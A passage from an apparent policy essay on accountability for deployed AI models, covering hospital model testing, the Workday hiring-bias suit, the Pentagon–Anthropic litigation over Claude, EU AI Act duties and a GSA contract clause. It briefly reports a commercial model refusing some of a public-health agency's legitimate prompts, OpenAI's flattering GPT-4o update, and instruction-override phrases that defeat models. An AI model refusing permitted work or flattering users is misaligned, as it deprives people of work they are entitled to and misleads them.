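| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Using the leading records vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Using another records vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Whether a hospital tests models for accuracy depends more on belonging to a health system than on size. The gap in testing is 35 percentage points between system members and independent hospitals, compared with 9 points between the largest and smallest hospitals. One plausible explanation is that a small hospital in a system can use the system's analysts. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health describes a similar pattern in 2023 data, with better-funded hospitals that built their own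 models more likely to test for accuracy and bias than hospitals that used outside developers' models. The hospitals most dependent on a vendor may therefore be the least able to check the vendor's models.

British rules require hospitals and developers to share this work. Under NHS guidance, the developer of a medical device, which can include software, is legally responsible for keeping it safe and monitoring it after sale. Hospitals and other adopters must help with that monitoring. When the developer wants to update a model, adopters must also assess the effect of the change and work with the developer to make sure it is safe. In England and Wales, a national standard makes such monitoring a legal requirement. An adopter that finds a problem should tell the developer and report it to the medicines and devices regulator through the Yellow Card system.

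This gives the hospital a job it has the information to do, without making it solely responsible for a fault it cannot repair. But the hospital needs someone to do the monitoring, and the American survey suggests that many hospitals would not have anyone.

### Employers and hiring software

US employers can be liable for discrimination by hiring software that they can't inspect. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) traces this to anti-discrimination laws that assume an employer controls the whole hiring process. That assumption made sense when the employer's own staff read every application. Now one company may supply the software that extracts information from CVs and another the algorithm that ranks candidates, while the employer sets the cut-off score.

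Bias can come from how the parts of a hiring system are combined. Sharma and Molamohammadi, who reviewed research and regulations rather than testing hiring systems, give the example of a CV reader that works without bias on its own but contributes to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. Employers often receive only a summary of how a vendor's tool works, and vendors know little about how their tools perform in different workplaces. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even if everyone cooperated, no single party could see enough to audit the whole system.

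An employer can still learn a good deal from a screening tool's results. Under a US guideline called the four-fifths rule, a selection process has an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If 50% of men and 35% of women pass, for example, the women's rate is only 70% of the men's. The employer then has to show that the process is related to the job and necessary for the business. The employer can calculate these rates from records of who applied and who passed, without access to the algorithm. But it would not know whether the CV reader, the ranking or its own cut-off caused the gap. Some employers lack even these records, because a recruitment platform can hold the applicant data and has no obligation to share it.

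New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools and publication of a summary. It puts all the obligations on employers, and a vendor can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted the reports. Employers have some discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so a missing report does not prove a violation, but it leaves outsiders with very little information. Annual audits are also poorly suited to catching drift, since a vendor can retrain a ranking algorithm a week after the audit, and regulations give no guidance on whether such changes require a new assessment.

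A lawsuit in California is testing whether the vendor can be liable too. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

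Workday argued that it was not the employer, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that it was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the traditional task of rejecting candidates to its software. She distinguished this from software that only applies criteria the employer has set, as a spreadsheet might. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claims proceed on behalf of a nationwide group of applicants.

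The case survived another challenge in June 2026, when the court refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The suit includes claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge found this "odd" because it would seem to expose the California-based company to the laws of every other state and country instead, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. By the end of June, no court had decided whether the software discriminated.

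Under Lin's reasoning, a vendor's liability depends on how much of the decision its software takes over, but this does not excuse the employer. The insurer's vendor might avoid liability under that reasoning if its model only applied the insurer's written rules. It would be less likely to do so if the model itself determined which claims looked suspicious.

Mobley's account also shows a limit on what deployers can detect. If one vendor's software wrongly rejected the same person at 100 companies, each company would see a single rejection. An employer with enough applicants might notice that a whole group was doing badly, but only the vendor or the applicant could see that the same person was rejected everywhere.

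### Which deployers can do the job

Critics of deployer accountability, like supporters of vendor accountability, object that the deployer cannot change the model. McKenzie (2026) warns in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* that banks are becoming accountable for systems they did not design and have no real insight into.

Supporters can reply that the insurer does not need to change the model to protect its claimants. It can test the model on claims it has already reviewed, stop using it for injury claims, have staff check every denial, or withdraw it. On this view, the insurer is accountable for its decision to keep using the model, not for the fault. It would be harsh to blame the insurer on the first day of a hidden change, but reasonable a month later if its reviewers had found the problem and it was still sending out unchecked denials.

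I find this reply convincing only for deployers that can actually take those steps.

 The sums depend on size, and not always in the way one might expect.

Suppose the insurer, which handles 10,000 claims a day, builds a test set of 2,000 claims a year at $40 per review. That costs $80,000, or about 2 cents per claim handled. A small insurer with 100 claims a day would pay about $2.19 per claim for the same test. It could test fewer claims, but it would then miss smaller changes in the error rate.

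Withdrawing the model is easier for the small insurer than for the large one. If one person can decide 20 claims a day, the small insurer needs five people to replace the model and the large one needs 500. The large insurer can afford to detect drift in the model but may have no quick way to do without it, especially if it has already let its claims staff go. A deployer that wants to be able to stop using the model has to keep some of the people it was supposed to replace, or pay for an alternative it can switch to.

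Sharma and Molamohammadi cite evidence that biased recommendations change recruiters' decisions, so a human reviewer who sees the model's answer first may simply agree with it. The insurer would get a better check by having staff decide some claims without seeing the model's recommendation, but this costs more than asking them to approve a list of denials.

The reply therefore works best for a large bank or hospital system that has its own analysts, reviews real outcomes and has kept a workable fallback. It also works for some small deployers that use the model for a modest number of decisions their staff could take back. It is weakest for an independent hospital that got its model with its records system and has nobody to test it. Such a hospital could pay an outside firm to test the model or share the work with other hospitals. If it can do neither, it can still avoid using the model for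 decisions where an unnoticed error would seriously harm a patient.

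## The case for giving the deployer control of the weights

A third view is that the deployer should hold the model as well as the data, because separating them is a mistake. Under the current split, a deployer accountable for a rented model answers for something another company can change, while an accountable vendor answers for cases it can't see. If an insurer or hospital will have to explain itself to a regulator anyway, supporters of this view think it should have the model too. Facchini observed that accountability assumes that whoever explains a system also decides when it changes, and they want to restore that condition.

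Control of the weights would most quickly help the deployer diagnose problems. Suppose the hypothetical insurer ran its claims model on its own machines, from files that no outsider could change. When wrongful denials rose from 2.0% to 2.6%, it could rule out a vendor's new filter, because its own records would show any change to the system. It could also rerun last month's claims with the same files and settings. If the results were the same as before, the model had not changed, and the insurer could start looking for what was different about this month's claims. It would still need its 200 daily reviews to notice the rise.

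### Ways to hand over a model

Open weights give the deployer the most control, since it can even retrain the model if it has the skill and the licence allows it. A deployer with an isolated copy of a closed model usually has no right to alter the weights.

Modification rights would fill part of that gap. These contract terms let the deployer change the model or hire someone else to do so. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the US military needs AI systems it can modify and upgrade, partly to keep new training data from harming them. It describes the military's strategy for acquiring the necessary rights as "conflicted". Modification rights are worth little to a deployer that lacks the training tools or the people to use them.

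With escrow, a neutral third party holds a copy of the weights and releases it to the deployer if an agreed event happens, such as the vendor going bankrupt or retiring the model. Businesses have long made similar arrangements for the source code of software they depend on. For a language model, the deposit would also have to include the software that runs it, its filters and its settings, and someone would have to check periodically that it all still worked.

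Escrow depends heavily on which event triggers the release of the weights. Anyone can verify a bankruptcy or a retirement, but a vendor's failure to repair a fault within 30 days is much harder to establish. The vendor can deny that there was a fault, and an insurer with five bad cases would struggle to prove otherwise. Even if the release went smoothly, the insurer would receive the same model with the same fault. Escrow therefore handles product drift reasonably well but does very little for repair. Vendors also have good reason to resist it, since the weights are among their most valuable assets and each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

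### The Pentagon and Claude

The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, spent much of 2026 in court with Anthropic over who controlled the company's Claude models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Department had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

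On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later remarked that the second option would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security, not a threat to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and within a week the Department had formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

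The Department's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also noted that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that the company did not object to that use.

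In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic said that it had no kill switch for the deployed models, could not operate any monitoring tools on them, and could influence them only before the Department put them to work. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence on this point in the California case. Anthropic also cannot patch an installed Claude model like ordinary software; it has to train a new model to replace the old one. Cloud companies and the Department then test the replacement on prompts that imitate real work, and Anthropic doesn't perform or supervise those tests.

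Michael's memo also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. That can't happen to an installed copy, because its weights don't change. Data drift is still possible, but Anthropic couldn't detect it because it can't see the Department's prompts.

### Two rulings under two laws

Judge Lin set aside one of the two designations on 27 August. The law behind it defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as a law about covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. By then the Department had backed away from its claims about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin replied that many of the military's technology suppliers could add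 unwanted functions in an update, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or being stubborn about a contract.

Lin also ruled against the government on constitutional grounds. She found that it had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond before acting. The Department remained free to choose another vendor.

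In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argued that the court's decision gave too little weight to the practical uncertainty an army faces when a vendor it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. This is a reasonable military version of the deployer's complaint, but it does not by itself make the vendor a saboteur.

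Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) quotes Michael confirming, a week after Lin's decision, that the other designation was still in force. That designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under that act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

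That court had refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges focused on the models' unpredictability. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

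On 25 September the court ruled for the Department by two votes to one. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and Bot Mutiny reports that the majority held this requires no bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also accepted the Department's choice of a clean break over a slow inquiry into every possible use of Claude by every major contractor.

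Anthropic had argued that it couldn't reach the installed copy. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On this reasoning, a deployer can lock the vendor out of its current copy, but it will soon want a newer one, which the vendor will also have made.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the act lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she read it as covering only deceptive acts intended to subvert a system. She did not think Congress had meant it to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her distinction between open and deceptive conduct is useful beyond this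 case, because a deployer that knows about a restriction can plan around it or buy something else, which it can't do when a change is kept from it.

The two courts did not contradict each other on the meaning of the laws, since the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition she applied. They differed more on why the government acted. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Department excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

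Neither ruling is likely to be final. The government had already appealed Lin's preliminary order from March, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that it was expected to appeal the August decision too. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

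Whatever happens on appeal, Katsas's remark about amber is the most important one for deployers, and it applies to every vendor. The company that replaces Anthropic will also train each new version of its model, even if it readily accepts the Department's contract terms. If that power is the danger, changing vendors only transfers it to another company. To remove the danger, the Department would need to be able to retrain a model itself, which it did not ask for.

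### What the contract allowed and what the software allowed

The dispute mixed up what the Department was allowed to do with Claude and who could change how Claude behaved. According to Lin's order, the usage policy was only a contractual limit, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. If the Department had broken the policy, Anthropic might never have found out, and the only technical obstacle would have been whatever reluctance the company had trained into the model.

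Signing the Department's terms would not have settled the second question either. Government lawyers told Lin that the Department worried Anthropic could secretly alter the model in advance, whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by agreeing to "all lawful uses".

A vendor can train a restriction into the weights as well as write it into the contract, and rewording the contract can't remove a restriction that is in the weights. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to work with classified material that its commercial models may refuse to handle. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using Anthropic's commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Once Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

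An insurer could face the same two problems. Its licence might forbid using the model for medical decisions, which new terms could fix quickly. Or the model might refuse to process injury claims because they contain medical words, in which case someone would have to change a filter or the weights. An insurer with an isolated copy and no modification rights would have to ask the vendor to make that change, much as the CDC did.

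### What control costs

A vendor can't repair a copy of the model that it can't reach. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, ChatGPT's users got the old version back in about a day without having to do anything. A deployer with its own copy has to hear about a fix, obtain it, test it and install it. The Department's tests of each new Claude model guard against bad updates, but they also delay good ones. If somebody discovers a phrase that reliably makes a model ignore its instructions, isolated copies could stay vulnerable for months after the vendor has protected everybody else.

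Delaying updates can sometimes help a deployer. The GPT-4o episode lasted about five days, so a deployer that waited a week before installing any update would have avoided it entirely. Whether waiting is safer than updating immediately depends on how often the vendor's changes make things worse for that deployer, and few deployers have kept the records needed to tell. With open weights, there may be no fix to wait for, because a developer that has published a model often has no duty to keep repairing it.

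The vendor also can no longer see misuse. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, a monitoring tool only records a risk score for each prompt and cannot affect what the model does. Anthropic cannot see the scores, so only someone inside the Department can review them. Misuse of published weights is even harder to monitor, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

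An insurer's claims department is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but its computers may be easier to break into than the vendor's. When the vendor stops seeing its traffic, the insurer also loses the benefit of monitoring across customers. A vendor might notice that injury claims from twenty insurers had all begun to trigger the same filter, whereas insurers with private copies would each have to work out the problem alone.

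The deployer must also pay for people and machines. Suppose the large insurer spends $1.5 million a year on engineers and hardware to run its own model, or about 41 cents for each of its 3.65 million claims. An insurer with 100 claims a day might need only two engineers and a small server, at $600,000 a year, but that is more than $16 a claim. Having a person decide each claim would cost $40, so the smaller insurer would lose a good part of the saving from automation. These figures cover only running the model. Repairing it takes rarer skills, and fine-tuning away one fault can introduce another.

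Finally, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. This may hardly matter to an insurer, since a model that reads roof claims well enough now will still do so after better models come out. It matters more to a military, or to a bank whose attackers have the newest models. According to Anthropic, Department officials had called Claude by far the best AI model available. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model even after the designation. The government evidently wanted the capability more than it feared the vendor, at least some of the time.

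### Who can afford it

Controlling the weights makes the most sense for a large deployer with a narrow task that changes slowly, such as the insurer with 10,000 claims a day. The insurer already has reviewers and can afford the engineers, and an open model that is some months old will probably be good enough. The insurer can also test a newer model beside the old one for as long as it likes, because no vendor can retire the old one. A big hospital system that uses a model to draft letters is in a similar position.

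A military or intelligence agency may need the best closed models on networks the vendor can't enter. An isolated copy meets that need, and the agency should test every new version, as the Department does. But before it depends on the first version, it should settle the terms for later ones, including how soon the vendor delivers fixes and whether the agency may modify the model itself. The Department demanded "all lawful uses" only after Claude was already in its systems, and then gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude.

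Most smaller deployers can't pay for any of this alone, but they can rent an open model from a hosting company for less. If the host withdraws the model or starts running it badly, the deployer can move the same weights to another host, so no single company can take the model away. The deployer still can't be sure that nobody has altered the settings, so version drift remains possible.

A deployer that takes the weights can no longer tell its regulator that the vendor must have changed something, and in the EU it may take on a manufacturer's liability if it retrains the model for a riskier purpose. This added responsibility is fair if the deployer has people who can find and fix faults. A small hospital that downloaded a model but had nobody to maintain it would be worse off than when it rented one, because the vendor would no longer find the faults the hospital missed.

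## The case for dividing the duties by law and contract

Most deployers can't afford to hold both the data and the weights, and neither side can correct the model alone. A fourth view is therefore that the split should remain, but each side should be required to provide what the other lacks.

In the hypothetical insurer's case, the vendor would announce changes to its filters, keep an old version running alongside the new one for a while, and fix the faults that only it can fix. The insurer would review a sample of its claims, send the vendor the ones that went wrong, and stop automatic denials while the cause of the errors was unclear.

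The main attraction of this arrangement is that it works before anyone knows what went wrong. A rule that makes the party at fault pay cannot be applied until someone establishes the cause, and nobody can do that on the day wrongful denials rise to 2.6%. A regulator could still check whether the vendor had announced its filter change and whether the insurer had reviewed its 200 claims. Each party would be liable for failing its own duty, whatever caused the denials.

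When a deployer and a vendor share responsibility for correction, each is likely to wait for the other if their contract only requires them to cooperate. This is less likely if the contract specifies an action, a trigger and a deadline for each duty. The EU has tried to write such duties into law, and the US government has tried to write them into its purchasing contracts.

### One fault under the EU AI Act

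Most duties in the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. Suppose an employer screens job applicants with a tool that a software company built on a vendor's model. The employer is the deployer, the software company is the provider of a high-risk system, and the vendor is the provider of a general-purpose model. The vendor then adjusts a filter that reacts to medical words, and the tool starts giving low scores to applicants who mention a past illness.

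Article 26 requires the employer to monitor the tool according to the software company's instructions and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 72 requires the software company to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as the tool is in use. Article 72 allows for deployers to supply this data but doesn't specify how much they must provide. A software company could therefore have a thorough monitoring plan but data on very few real outcomes.

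Once the employer has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the tool and inform both the software company and the national market surveillance authority. This duty applies whether the cause is the filter, the tool or the employer's own settings.

Some faults also count as serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination against disabled applicants could qualify. The employer must tell the software company about a serious incident immediately. Under Article 73, the company normally has at most 15 days to report it to the authority, 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for the most widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

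Under Article 20, a provider that considers, or has reason to consider, its system non-compliant must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem.

The software company, however, can't adjust the vendor's filter. It can rewrite its own prompts or switch the tool off, but the repair depends on the vendor, which is two steps away from the rejected applicants. Article 25 tries to address this by requiring the software company and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will provide. How quickly the vendor has to respond to a complaint about its filter therefore depends on what the software company negotiated. The employer, which has the evidence, is not a party to that agreement.

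Evidence can also disappear along the chain. Under Article 73, the software company must inform the authorities before it alters the tool in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. But the vendor could change the filter again the next morning for unrelated reasons, and the software company might never be able to reproduce the fault.

### Which duties apply now

Vendors' duties are already in force. Since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on their models up-to-date documentation on the models' capabilities and limitations. The Commission has been able to enforce this with fines since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The documentation covers matters such as intended tasks, architecture and training data,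 but the Commission's list of its contents doesn't include changes to filters or default settings, which cause version drift.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of EU amendments, postponed the high-risk duties that were due to start in August 2026. Articles 20, 25 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, but they concern the same high-risk systems and will have little practical effect before those dates. For now, the vendor has to describe its model, but the employer has no duty under the Act to monitor how the model affects applicants.

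The insurer may stay outside this chain even after 2027. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but it does not mention claims handling. Sixty extra wrongful denials of roof claims a day would probably trigger none of the duties in the five articles unless the insurer and its vendor had written those duties into their contract.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

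A deployer can take on a provider's duties under the Act, sometimes without meaning to. Under Article 25, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee it in its assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or changes the system's intended purpose.

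An employer could take the last of these routes with a single prompt, by telling an ordinary office chatbot to rank job applicants. The employer would then have repurposed the chatbot for a high-risk use without training a model. It would have the same duties to monitor, report and correct as the software company in the earlier example, but none of that company's expertise.

The original provider must normally help the new one by supplying information and reasonable technical access. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The exception makes sense for a company that built a recipe chatbot, but it also gives every supplier a reason to prohibit such changes in its terms.

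Suppliers do exclude high-risk uses. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes how two companies tried to work out their position under the Act. Unique AI, a Swiss company, sells banks and insurers a platform for AI agents. It considers itself a distributor for most of its clients, partly because it leaves the underlying models unaltered and excludes high-risk uses. The other company, an IT firm that sells chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4, ruled out high-risk uses through its usage policy and technical restrictions. It had struggled to make sure OpenAI delivered the documentation it thought it needed, but concluded that it could comply without OpenAI's documents and decided to keep its own.

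Both companies' choices look sensible for them. But a bank that used such a platform for a high-risk purpose anyway could become a provider with no right to the supplier's help, and could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its global annual revenue. The Act would then make the bank responsible for correcting the model, even though it would not have the weights and no one would be obliged to explain them. The bank would deserve some of the blame for ignoring a clear warning, but blaming it would not help its customers get the fault repaired.

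### The one-third guideline

A deployer that fine-tunes a model might also become the provider of a new general-purpose model. The Commission has tried to make this rare. Under its guidelines, the deployer becomes a provider if its modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

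where a token is a word or piece of a word that the model processes. Each weight takes part in about two arithmetic operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training process works out how to adjust the weights.

A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would have used about

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

One third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning all the model's weights on 100 million tokens would take about

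6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations,

which is 50,000 times below the line. To reach the line, a deployer would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens. If each of the large insurer's claims came to 1,000 tokens, a full year of claims would supply 3.65 billion tokens, so the insurer would need almost 1,400 years of claims.

Deployers often don't know how much compute a closed model took to train. If they can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at one third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The fine-tuning run above would use about 1/80,000 of the first threshold and about 1/800 of the second.

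Critics object that compute measures the work that went into a change rather than its effect. Endal and colleagues note that a modification may need little compute and still greatly alter a model's behaviour and risks. People raised this problem during the Commission's consultation, and the EU's AI Office acknowledged it. Endal and colleagues also cite Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who say that fine-tuning a model, or manipulating its parameters to get round its restrictions, can be a substantial change.

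The guidelines leave some room for this criticism. They call the threshold indicative, and their underlying test is whether a change could significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's FAQ is less flexible. It says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it equates with crossing the one-third threshold. Neither document settles the question, because the guidelines are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

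The criticism is right about behaviour, but moving the line would help correction less than it might seem. A deployer that crosses the line only has to document its own modification, including the new training data. Extending that duty to every company that fine-tunes a model would create a lot of paperwork without necessarily leading to any repairs. The high-risk rules apply regardless of how much computing power a modification used.

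The Act leaves a gap for consequential uses that are not on the high-risk list. If the insurer fine-tunes a model on last year's decisions, it is far below the compute threshold and probably outside the high-risk rules. If the model picks up that year's stricter standards, the Act doesn't require anyone to record how the fine-tuning changed the denials. A contract could fill this gap without much extra work by requiring the insurer to run the same test claims before and after fine-tuning and keep both sets of results.

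### The US government's contract clause

The US government, a very large deployer, has relied on its purchasing power. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has written a standard clause for contracts involving language models, 552.239-7001, which took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation" from its regulations, so it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule. Officials can also add it to existing contracts.

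The clause covers several of the things the insurer lacked when its error rate rose. A contractor must notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the model's outputs less accurate or truthful. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm it found (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). An insurer that received such a notice about a filter for medical words would know to check that filter first when looking for the cause of its errors.

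Before replacing or discontinuing a model, the contractor must also use reasonable efforts to let the government use the successor alongside the old model. This overlap lasts at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. During that time, the government can send the same requests to both models and compare the answers.

The government may also run its own automated tests on the version of the system its staff use, and the contractor must make its best efforts to supply the necessary tools. Testing that version matters because a demonstration copy might have different filters and settings. Zava notes that for systems that work in several steps, the contractor must provide a summary of the recorded steps, including which model handled a request and which sources it looked up. This could help distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in a document the model had read.

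The notice and access terms do not oblige the contractor to undo a harmful change. The government's leverage comes from its right to suspend the model at any time and, eventually, to end the contract. The US government is a large enough buyer that this is probably enough to make a vendor take its objections seriously.

Limits on data, however, can keep a vendor from seeing the failing cases it needs to diagnose a fault. Outside companies that provide hosting, support or maintenance may see government data only as far as the contract requires. The March draft of GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), barred contractors from using the data to train or improve AI models for other customers, and the June draft also prohibited training on it. Agencies have good reasons for these limits, since their prompts can reveal investigations or plans.

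*Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, criticized a related limit on feedback in the June draft. The Coalition argued that a contractor that found a defect through automated monitoring of a government system could not use that information to fix its commercial product, even if the fix contained no government data. This slightly overstates the draft, which restricted feedback only if it contained government data and confidential information. But the draft counted both prompts and answers as government data, so the most useful fault reports, which include the failing case, were also the most likely to be restricted.

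The draft did allow contractors to use such feedback to perform the government's own contract. That works for a filter setting that applies to one customer, but it is harder to apply to a fault in shared weights, because a vendor can't retrain those for the government without also improving the product for everyone else. A workable contract would let the vendor use a failing case to find and test a repair but forbid adding the case itself to the training data.

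### From the March draft to the final clause

GSA published a draft in March, revised it in June and released the final text at the end of September. The March draft would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose", almost the same terms that the Department of War had just demanded of Anthropic. It would also have barred the model from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies, but it stated that this did not require the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights.

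Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft narrowed the licence to the purposes of each contract and that contractors would not have to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets. The table compares the parts that matter most for correction.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts where a language model processes government data, except for common products and incidental uses | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
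| Who answers for the model's owner | The contractor | The contractor, which passes duties to four defined types of supplier | The contractor, which passes duties to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Access to a successor | 30 or 15 days, with reasonable efforts | The same | The same |
| When the government can suspend use | Until the contractor resolves the problem | Until the contractor resolves the problem | At any time |
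| What the contractor owes towards removing the system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped costs, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem | Up to 25% of the affected order |

Neither round of comments changed the overlap between old and new models. The argument was mostly about who has to fulfill the clause's promises.

The Coalition complained mainly that most contractors don't own the model. They configure or use somebody else's, so they can't inspect its training or force changes to the owner's standard terms. The June draft would have made them liable for removal costs if they failed to remedy certain kinds of bias, even when the bias came from the base model and they had configured everything correctly. The Coalition asked for protection whenever a vendor's refusal to cooperate caused a contractor to break the clause.

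Others objected to how the draft passed duties down the supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, pointed out that the June draft applied to developers who might have no part in the government's contract. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who may not know that a contractor has downloaded their model. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

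Nvidia proposed a principle for dividing the duties: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA moved a long way towards this principle in the final text of its AI contract clause. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final text defines a subcontractor as a supplier that handles government data, and drops the June draft's definitions of developers and other roles.

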